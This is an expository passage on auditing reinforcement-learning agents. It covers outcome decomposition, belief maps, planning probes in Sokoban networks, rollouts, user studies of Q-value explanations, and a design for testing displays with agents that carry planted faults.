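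### Predicting events as well as rewards

A reviewer often cares about events that carry no reward of their own, such as a taxi stopping for fuel. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict any outcome o that a designer can define, for each step h in the future:

$$O_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,]$$

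The agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. If o is the reward, this is the same split as before, without the discount. If o is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability that the event happens on step h.

The method learns running totals. Let F_h be the expected discounted amount of the outcome over steps 0 to h. Each total learns from the next shorter one in the following state, and subtracting neighbouring totals leaves a single step:

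$$F_h(s,a) \leftarrow o + \gamma F_{h-1}(s',a'), \qquad O_h(s,a) = \frac{F_h(s,a) - F_{h-1}(s,a)}{\gamma^h}$$

The later action a′ has to come from the policy under review, but the first can be any action in the training data, so the method also covers actions the agent would not choose. It leaves the agent unchanged, which suits an audit better than retraining does.

The shifted targets of Towers and colleagues make it possible to learn the single-step figures directly from data that a different policy collected. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that nobody could do this, which is true of averaging over recorded episodes. The subtraction can also give a negative probability when the two totals are slightly wrong, and a display should flag this as an error rather than round it up to zero.

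The method was tested on a version of the Taxi problem with fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel, even if traffic makes it fail, which happens 10% of the time. The taxi receives a reward of 10 for picking up the passenger, 20 for dropping them off, and -100 for running out of fuel.

Two states that differed only in fuel led to very different predictions. With ten units, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger on step 4 or 5 and finish on step 9 or 10. With nine, it would probably refuel between steps 4 and 12 and finish between steps 23 and 29. Even with ten units, the taxi had some chance of refuelling, because it turns back to the petrol station if it meets traffic early on. A Q-value includes the effect of this fallback plan on the return, but a reader can't tell from the value that the plan exists.

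In another state, the agent's preferred action was to go south, with the pick-up most likely on step 2 and the drop-off on step 7. The taxi also had a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel on step 6. This is roughly what we would expect if it had just enough fuel for six moves, since the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. Going east meant refuelling first, which made the trip longer and carried a comparable risk. The agent's choice was reasonable, but a reviewer would want to know how the taxi came to have so little fuel.

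Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones, which they could calculate because the problem is small. The first column of numbers gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for actions the taxi chose.

| Event | Typical error | Worst error, chosen actions | Worst error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pick-up | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
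| Refuelling | 0.007 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.016 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.022 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. The typical errors are small, which supports this, but a small average error is easy to achieve when most events are very unlikely on most steps. The worst errors are large, especially for actions the taxi didn't choose, and comparing two actions requires figures for those unchosen actions. Most of the errors are underestimates, because the totals start at zero and those covering more steps can't become accurate until those covering fewer steps do. They therefore label the missing probability "terminated/unknown", which is more honest than rescaling the rest to 100%.

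### Why nobody can recover the route from the Q-values

Neither kind of split shows where the agent is going, unless someone has defined reaching a particular place as an event. Two routes that give the same rewards at the same times have identical lists of expected rewards.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) that a reviewer can't in general fill this gap afterwards from the Q-values. In their example, one action at the start leads to an upper room and the other to a lower room, and neither action gives a reward. Each room has one exit that gives a reward of 2 and another that gives 1. Rewards aren't discounted, so both actions at the start have a Q-value of 2, and a state value of 2 doesn't show whether the agent will finish at the top or the bottom.

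With a map of the rooms and the Q-values for every exit, a reviewer could follow the best action from room to room and work out everything except the tie at the start. Changing the example to remove the tie makes the proof more convincing. In the new version, a robot presses a button and a lift takes it to another floor. The lift always goes to the first floor in one building and always to the second in another. Each floor has a parcel worth 2, and the robot has practised on both. Its complete table of Q-values is the same in both buildings, so a reviewer can't work out from the table alone which floor it will go to.

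Two agents can have the same Q-values and take different routes. Yau and colleagues point out that this rules out training another program to predict an agent's behaviour from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

### Recording expected states during training

Their remedy is to record the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside the Q-values, the program keeps a "belief map", H(s,a), which lists how often the agent can expect to be in each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. The update is the one for Q-learning, with the reward replaced by a marker that adds 1 to the entry for the current state and action:

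$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^+) - H(s,a)\,]$$

Here a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. In the corridor, the map for stepping forward from the tenth cell has an entry of 0.99^5, or 0.951, for the cell five steps ahead and 0.904 for the goal. In the map for stepping back, the tenth cell counts twice, once now and once two steps later, so its entry is 1.98. The entry for the goal is 0.886.

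Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action and adding the results gives the Q-value. In the corridor, only the goal gives a reward, so the goal's entries of 0.904 and 0.886 are the two Q-values. Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-values match after every update, as long as both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. The proof works because each update applies the same arithmetic to both tables. It doesn't cover neural networks, which start from random weights, although the maps were still informative when they tested them with networks.

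A belief map can explain mistakes that watching the agent wouldn't. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. Its belief map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the chance of going over 21 with another card. A simulation with properly shuffled cards would show what happens after each choice, but not this mistaken estimate.

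In the ordinary Taxi problem, Yau and colleagues compared the maps for the two best actions in a state. Moving east had a Q-value of 7.71 and moving south 7.08, and the maps showed two different routes that Yau and colleagues describe as equally good. The difference in Q-values is probably a learning error, because the standard game gives a reward of −1 per step and they used γ = 1, so fully learned Q-values would be whole numbers. In another state, the map for the second-best action showed the taxi stuck in place.

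A belief map doesn't show the order of events because it adds up visits over time. At γ = 0.99, an entry of 0.5 could be a place that the agent has a 50% chance of reaching now or one that it is certain to reach in 69 steps. When several routes are possible, the map also overlays them. Early in a taxi ride, the trip to the passenger and the trip to the destination overlap, and the map becomes clear only as the ride goes on.

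Size is the main obstacle to using belief maps widely. The Taxi problem has 500 states and six actions, so there are 3,000 maps with 3,000 entries each, or nine million numbers for a 5 × 5 grid. Yau and colleagues suggest recording a few meaningful concepts instead of every state. A chess program's map could then show that a move is likely to lead to a pinned knight. Someone would still have to choose the concepts, and a subgoal nobody thought of would be missing from the map.

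### Changes of plan and people who step in

A Q-value is calculated as if the current policy will continue, so it includes the effects of any fallback already in that policy, such as the taxi's return to the petrol station. It doesn't include the effects of the developer updating the policy or a person taking over halfway.

Suppose a supervisor has a 2% chance of stopping the corridor agent on each step, which ends the run without a reward. Ten steps from the goal, the expected return is (0.99 × 0.98)^10, or 0.739, but the display still shows 0.904 if nobody stopped the agent during training. The displayed value can also be too low. A robot near a staircase may have a very low value because it often falls when following its policy, even though in practice someone always catches it.

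If people intervened during training, the values may be accurate only if people keep intervening. The laundry-folding robot's critic learned partly from human corrections, so its forecasts could be too high for a robot working alone. A reviewer should ask how often people intervened in the training data and whether they will intervene as often after deployment.

Q-values also don't reflect the benefit of keeping options open, unless the robot was sometimes redirected in training. Say two ten-step routes lead to the same room, but on one of them a door locks behind the robot. Both have a Q-value of 0.904. If there is a one-in-five chance that someone redirects the robot halfway, and the locked door then adds 20 steps, that route takes four more steps on average. A reviewer can use the performance difference lemma to calculate how a change of plan would affect the expected return, but only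 if they know the new policy and which states it will lead to.

### Plans inside an agent's network

Some agents work out a plan that their values don't show. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of agent called DRC, which has an actor and a critic but no built-in model of the game's rules. Its network has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square.

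Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this memory. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to use the numbers at one square to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, so the network was still improving its plan.

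A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the memory. They built levels where a box could take a short or a long route, then added numbers to the memory that stood for "never push a box here" along the short route and for the first push of the long one. The agent then solved 56% to 81% of the levels by the long route, depending on which layer of the network they edited. With random numbers of similar size, it did so in 4% to 32%. Similar edits to redirect the agent's own walking route worked in 90% to 99% of cases.

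Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them guide its actions. The edits are strong evidence that the agent's plans guide its actions. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the agent started on an obvious route, found it blocked and switched to a longer one.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a probe on an agent of the same type predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. The team also looked for where the network stored the value of each plan, but found no sign of separate values for different plans. A probe given only the memory's average over the whole board could reproduce over 95% of the variation in the critic's output, probably by counting the squares that the agent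 had yet to step on.

Such a count is enough because of how the agent is rewarded. The agent loses 0.1 per step, gets 1 for each box on a target and gets 10 for finishing. Once it is on course to finish, the remaining reward depends mostly on how many steps it needs, so two completely different 30-step solutions would have nearly the same state value.

Early in a level, the agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and that about 75% of the early circles disappeared when they made the agent wait six steps first. The agent apparently walks in circles to give its network more time to compute. A reviewer with only a value display would probably report the circles as wasted moves.

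*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, found the plan in particular channels of the memory, each tied to one direction of movement. Erasing what 37 of these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 41%. Doing the same to the 37 channels that don't store plans lowered it by 10.5%. Some of the plan channels store moves that the agent will make much later, for example when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions.

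In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the network at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. This corrects the 2024 study, which found no evidence of two plans at once. The routes are equally long, so a state value would be the same for both.

The 2025 study also found that the network tends to pick the route that first connects a box to a target as the plan grows outwards from both ends, and doesn't choose by comparing the routes' rewards. This is usually the shorter route, but the researchers used what they had learned to make the agent take a longer one. They think the critic only counts the squares in the finished plan. If so, its output gives the plan's length but not the reason the agent chose that plan.

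These results come from small networks playing a puzzle on a grid, where positions in the network's memory correspond closely to positions on the board. The 2025 team found the same mechanisms in four other trained networks, and Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Researchers must also guess what a plan would look like before they can search for it with a probe.

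The value display doesn't show whether the agent plans ahead. In the corridor, a Q-learning agent with a table looks up the Q-values of the two actions in its current cell and takes the action with the larger one. It has no plan, yet its state values can be as accurate as those of an agent that has worked out its next 50 moves.

### Running the agent forward

The obvious supplement is a rollout, in which the auditor copies the current situation into a simulator and watches the agent run. A rollout shows the states the agent visits, in order, any subgoals it reaches on the way, and what it does when something goes wrong. This method works even if the agent has no plan or critic.

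Showing only the most likely future can be misleading. Suppose a taxi trip takes eight moves and the most likely outcome, with a 43% chance, is that the taxi meets no traffic. A display of that one trip would leave out the petrol station and the empty tank. Ruggeri and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method that explained decisions by comparing the most likely futures. They add that the method needs a fully known model of the environment.

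Many random rollouts are better, but like any random sample, they can miss rare events. Predicted probabilities have an advantage here because they draw on all of the training data, but they may contain errors that a rollout in an accurate simulator would not.

Without a simulator, a developer can train a network to predict the next state and feed each prediction back in to generate a rollout. Small errors build up. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, only about 37% of rollouts will get through 100 steps without one. A predicted rollout can look plausible and still end in a place the real robot would never reach.

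A copy of the situation needs to include the agent's memory. The Sokoban agent's plan exists only in its network's memory, so a rollout that started from the board alone would make the agent plan again from scratch, and it might choose a different route. The simulator also needs to include other people and agents who affect the outcome, such as the supervisor who stops the robot.

Even an accurate rollout shows only what the agent will do, whereas a belief map shows which future states went into its Q-values. Yau and colleagues list several reasons why the two can differ, including a test environment that doesn't match the training environment and systematic errors in the learning method. A reviewer who has both should look for disagreements between them. If the blackjack player's map gives a much higher probability of going over 21 than the rate in 1,000 simulated hands, the gap comes from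 an error in what the agent learned, not from luck.

Rollouts should run well past the effective horizon, and the reviewer should add up their rewards without discounting. The penalty of 100 that arrives after a minute changes the displayed Q-value by only 0.01, but the undiscounted total for a 900-step rollout includes all of it.

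## Whether value displays help people judge an agent

A simulator can show whether the displayed values are accurate, but finding out whether they help people judge the agent better takes an experiment on people. Researchers have run several such experiments but measured different things in them.

Researchers can most easily measure whether people like a display, such as whether they rate it as clear or useful. They can also test whether people can predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, and catch its bad decisions. The reviewer's job is to catch bad decisions, and doing well on the other measures doesn't guarantee that. For example, a passenger whose car has driven through three red lights can predict that it will drive through the fourth without knowing why. A passenger who likes the car's dashboard may also fail to notice that the car is running red lights.

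### Ratings of usefulness

The trial by Cruz and colleagues found the largest difference between two ways of presenting the same estimates. They recruited 228 people online and analysed responses from 183, excluding those who finished the survey in under five minutes. Each participant saw a robot take eight actions across four scenarios, such as crossing a floor of rooms or sorting objects by colour. After each action, the robot explained it with either a Q-value or a chance of success, chosen at random, and the participant rated the explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

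| Self-rated expertise in machine learning | Q-value | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 out of 10 (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 8 to 10 out of 10 (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

Non-experts rated Q-values slightly higher when the robot compared two actions (2.50) than when it gave only one number (1.38). This makes sense because a single Q-value means little without the values of the alternatives. However, the robot explained different actions in the two formats, so the format may not fully account for the difference in ratings.

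The published significance tests compare each average score with 5, the middle of the scale, not the two kinds of explanation with each other. They therefore show only that people's ratings weren't centred on 5. This hardly matters for non-experts, because the gap of 5.6 points between the two kinds is about twice the standard deviation of the ratings. But the gap for experts is only 1.0, and we can't tell from these tests whether it is more than chance.

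A bigger limitation is that nobody had to use the explanations. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants did not perform the tasks. Participants also couldn't tell whether a percentage was right, and some of the percentages came from the formula that treats delay as risk. The ratings are good evidence that a bare Q-value means almost nothing to most people, but they don't show that a percentage helps anyone judge a robot.

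Mishra and colleagues also relied on ratings when they tested PolicyExplainer, the dashboard with eight panels. Ten computer science students who were not experts in reinforcement learning compared its visual explanations with text explanations of the same agent. They told the experimenter when they thought they had understood each explanation, but nobody checked whether they had understood it correctly. All ten preferred the visual version, and they rated it significantly higher for ease of understanding, trust and mental effort.

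Four of the students found the Q-values intuitive. One noticed that two moves had the same value because both would finish the task in the same number of steps, which is how a reviewer should read them. But the study compared a whole dashboard with text, so we can't tell how much the Q-values contributed. Three HIV researchers were also shown the dashboard, with an agent that recommends drug treatments. They found it easy to use, though one suggested replacing the Q-values with confidence values.

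### Predicting the agent's next move

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested predictions directly. Their agent had to cross a small grid to a green square, going either up or down around some coloured shapes. Touching certain shapes ended the episode with a penalty, but the 81 participants didn't know which ones.

Each participant predicted three episodes. The first prediction was always wrong, because the researchers chose which shape was dangerous after the participant guessed. The participant then saw the correct answer, with or without an explanation, and predicted the second and third episodes, in which the same kind of shape stayed dangerous. Judging from the percentages, each group had 19 to 21 people.

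| Explanation | Second episode right | Third episode right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Heatmap of values | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| Q-values | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Text naming the source of reward | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |

Of the 20 people who saw only what the agent did, 11 got both predictions right. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so people learned a good deal just from seeing the agent's behavior. Of the 21 who also saw Q-values, 14 got both right, a rate about 12 percentage points higher. A study would need roughly 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. This result is therefore compatible with Q-values helping considerably or making predictions worse.

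The text that named the source of reward did significantly better than no explanation. It also did better than the Q-values (18 of 21 people versus 14 of 21), but that difference was not significant.

The Q-values didn't get a very fair test. In one example, the explanation gave a "Q average" of 9.84 if the agent went up and 9.66 if it went down. These are averages over all the states on each path, which hides much of what a Q-value can show about a choice. Suppose two routes in the corridor take 10 and 20 steps to reach the goal. Their values at the start are 0.904 and 0.818, a gap of 0.086. Averaging the values over each route instead gives 0.947 and 0.901, and the gap falls to 0.045. Averaging would also dilute the effect of a short stretch of danger on a long path.

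The scale was also unclear, and participants learned only that higher was better. Under the stated rewards, the agent could earn at most 1 per episode, so 9.84 must be in some other unit or wrong.

Few people used the numbers. Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked participants to explain each prediction and checked whether they mentioned the kind of information they had been shown. Only 28% of the Q-value group and 21% of the heatmap group did, compared with 71% of those who read about the source of reward. People with Q-values mostly reasoned from where the goal was or what the agent had done before. Even if their better predictions weren't due to chance, it would be hard to attribute them to the Q-values.

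The most successful explanations were, for example, that going down would take the agent past dangerous blue obstacles and that going up felt safer. These identified the dangerous shape, which was the one fact people needed. The result is fair because an audit may depend on a fact like that, but the puzzle suited the explanation unusually well.

These explanations were also less accurate than their success suggests. They come from separate networks, one for each source of reward. Each network learns as if the agent were heading for its own source, even when that source is a penalty. It therefore measures how close a danger is, and not how likely the agent is to run into it. When the researchers added up the networks' outputs, the combination picked the same action as the agent in 72% of cases. A developer could write similar sentences from a properly decomposed Q-value, whose parts describe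 what the agent really expects, but this study didn't test that. (The reward bars in the study by Anderson and colleagues improved people's descriptions of an agent, but not their predictions overall.)

A prediction test can also be so easy that people pass it without understanding the agent. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked what the tree would do. The inputs had names like "Feature 2" and no stated meaning, so anyone who followed the branches carefully could answer correctly without knowing anything about Pac-Man, ghosts or the original agent. The study didn't show participants any values, but a value display can have the same problem. If it shows a Q-learning agent's Q-values for the current state, a participant can predict the next action by picking the one with the highest Q-value.

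### Identifying the agent's goal

An agent's goal is harder to identify. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for every step it survived. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so it tried to die quickly.

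One hundred people looked at game situations, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. One kind used the temporal reward decomposition from the previous section to describe the expected rewards over the next 40 steps in words and a chart.

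| Explanation | Right answers | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants did better than chance with the reward summaries mostly because of the agent whose goal was to die. It was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus signs, and they identified it 50.5% of the time. They identified the other three goals about 30% of the time on average. Fewer than one participant in ten got at least three of the four reward questions right, compared with about one in 20 expected from guessing.

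An engineer who knew the reward functions might do much better. A reward of 0.5 for every step survived should produce an almost flat chart, while rewards for dots should produce frequent peaks and rewards for pills and ghosts should produce rarer ones. Towers and colleagues point out that telling these goals apart required knowing the reward functions and paying extra attention. Their participants came from the general public, and several said the explanations or the task confused them. The result is discouraging for showing such charts to the public, but it doesn't settle whether they help developers.

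Only the videos led to better-than-chance accuracy for every goal. With them, accuracy was highest for the agent that ate pills and ghosts (69.3%) and lowest for the agent that ate dots (40.5%), which people often mistook for the pills-and-ghosts agent. The videos' overall result fits the previous section's advice to watch the agent run forward. However, the study had no group that judged the agent without an explanation, so we can't tell how much any of the four explanations added to an ordinary look at the game.

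Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. With reward summaries, they said they were "confident" or "very confident" in 45% of their answers, but 37% of those answers were correct. With videos, more confident answers were usually more accurate. With descriptions of the next action, the most confident answers were right 21% of the time, which is below chance.

Asking users how well they understood each display would have done little to help a developer choose between these two. People felt they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but the videos led to nearly twice as many right answers.

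In the grid study, by contrast, people who called their explanation useful were usually right, since about 89% of them predicted both episodes correctly. But they had seen the correct answer after every prediction, so they could tell whether the explanation was helping. Auditors rarely get such quick feedback, so the Ms. Pac-Man result is probably the better guide.

### Clinicians and treatment advice

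The people in these studies had nothing at stake. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians made decisions about real patient cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI Clinician, a model trained on hospital records, provided advice. It sorts patients into 750 states, estimates a Q-value for each of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and recommends the combination with the highest Q-value.

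Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their own decisions and made the AI seem more useful to them, but didn't appear to change how often they agreed with its advice. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and others relied on at least part of it in every decision. A third group accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole. The rest followed some parts of a recommendation and adjusted, rejected or put off others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating.

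When a clinician negotiates with such advice, the Q-value behind it may not apply to the treatment the patient gets. For example, the clinician might give the recommended fluids but halve the vasopressor and ignore the next recommendation, while the displayed value assumes that the clinician follows all of the advice. The designer could show the Q-value of the combination the clinician chose, but that value would still assume that later treatment follows the model's recommendations.

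Nobody knows the right treatment for an individual patient with sepsis, so the study couldn't measure how often clinicians caught bad advice. If some of the advice was bad, the explanations may have made clinicians more confident without helping them spot it.

### Catching a bad decision

None of these studies planted errors in an agent and counted how many people found them with a value display.

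| Study | Ratings | Next action | Goal | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mishra and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Towers and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Qian and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for a copy of the agent | No | No |

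Huang and colleagues came closest to testing whether value displays help people judge an agent, using deliberately faulty sets of Pong states. But they measured trust, which can fall without the person knowing what is wrong. Their participants also judged selected states without seeing the states' values.

The PolicyExplainer study also came close to testing whether value displays help people judge an agent, because Mishra and colleagues didn't tell the students about the box-carrying robot's habit of carrying one box at a time. In a ten-minute session, the students imagined they were supervisors who had to report anything unexpected. All ten looked at the robot and found it the most interesting of the three agents. Mishra and colleagues report that the explanations helped the students understand the robot's reasoning, but not how many students noticed the habit unaided or how many thought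 it was a mistake.

That last figure would have been the most useful. Someone who has read the dashboard's rule for when the robot picks up a box can predict every pickup from then on, and may stop asking whether the robot should behave that way. A display could therefore improve people's predictions while making them worse at catching faults. We can't tell how often this happens from studies that measure only predictions.

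### How to test a display

A team that wants to audit with a value display should test it on the kind of people who will do the auditing. One group rated Q-values at 1.94 and another at 7.33, so one group's reaction is a poor predictor of another's.

The test needs agents with known faults, and the faults need to differ in how they affect the display. For the delivery robot from earlier, the team could prepare four versions:

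| Version | Behaviour | What a display of total Q-values shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sound agent | Good | Accurate values |
| Software replaces the robot's choice in a few situations | Sometimes bad | The robot takes an action that isn't the highest-rated |
| Designer removes the collision penalty before training | Bad near people | High values for the dangerous action |
| Team corrupts the displayed values but not the ones the robot uses | Good | Wrong values |

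The display should make the replaced actions easy to spot. The missing penalty is the most important case because even accurate values can make a dangerous action look good when the penalty is absent. If people with the display miss this fault more often than people without it, the display is falsely reassuring them. The corrupted values test whether reviewers blame a sound robot for a broken display. The team should also confirm in a simulator that each planted fault causes harm, because reviewers shouldn't have to catch harmless faults.

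Participants should then be randomly assigned to three groups. One group watches clips of the robot without the display, and another watches the same clips with it for the same length of time. A third should see a placebo, such as a display whose numbers come from unrelated clips, to show how much of any change in confidence comes from just having numbers on the screen. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared actionable explanations with empty ones and with none. The average error was 2.52 with actionable explanations, 3.05 with empty ones and 2.87 with none, but satisfaction with the practice session didn't differ significantly between the groups.

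Before the test, the team should check that people understand the display, for example by asking whether a value of 0.904 means a 90% chance of reaching the goal. *CausalXRL* (2026), which had people play the same role with a strategy game, gave participants a quiz. The experimenter went over any concept a participant got wrong and would have excluded anyone who failed three times. Excluding people makes a display look better than it will be in practice, so the team should also report the results for everyone who started. The team should also copy the study's questions about what would happen several steps later, which people can't answer by picking the tallest bar.

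For each clip, the participant answers three questions:

1. Would you stop the robot here?
2. How sure are you, from 50% to 100%?
3. What, if anything, is wrong?

Participants shouldn't learn the right answer until the end, because feedback would teach them about the agent even if the display didn't. The last question shows whether a participant found the fault or only felt uneasy.

The team has to count false alarms as well as faults caught. Suppose the results, which are invented here, look like this:

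| Group | Faults caught | Good decisions stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Video and display | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

The group that saw the display caught 50% more faults than the group that didn't, but only because the display made people more suspicious of every decision. They were slightly worse at telling bad decisions from good ones. In real use, where perhaps one decision in 100 is bad, about 1.3% of the decisions that the display group stopped would be faulty, compared with about 2.0% for the other group.

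Confidence should be scored separately from accuracy. A simple measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.24 by always saying 60% but 0.33 by always saying 90%, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. A display that raises confidence from 60% to 90% while accuracy stays at 60% therefore does harm that a test of accuracy alone would not detect.

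Some missed faults also matter more than others. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) scored people by regret, which measures how far an answer falls short of the best one, because marking answers only right or wrong was too coarse. An audit team could weight each missed fault by how much undiscounted return the agent loses because of it. The study also retested people 24 to 36 hours later. A similar retest in an audit would show whether reviewers still read the display correctly the next day. Only 30 of the study's 39 participants came back, so a team planning a second session should recruit extra people.

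Most studies in this area are too small to detect a modest benefit. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) divided 38 people into three groups and calculated afterwards that, for its first hypothesis, it could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.86 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the typical person with an explanation would do better than about 80% of those without one.

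A team needs about 170 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% of faults caught. One person's judgements aren't independent, because some people are more careful than others. If the correlation between judgements by the same person is 0.1, 20 faulty clips judged by one person count as about seven independent judgements, so 25 people per group would be enough. The clips should cover several faults, or the result will apply only to the one tested.

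The team can ask a separate group for a verdict before the display appears and again afterwards, and count how many people abandon a correct answer after seeing the display. If that number is high for the missing penalty, reviewers should record their own judgement of each clip before they look at the values.
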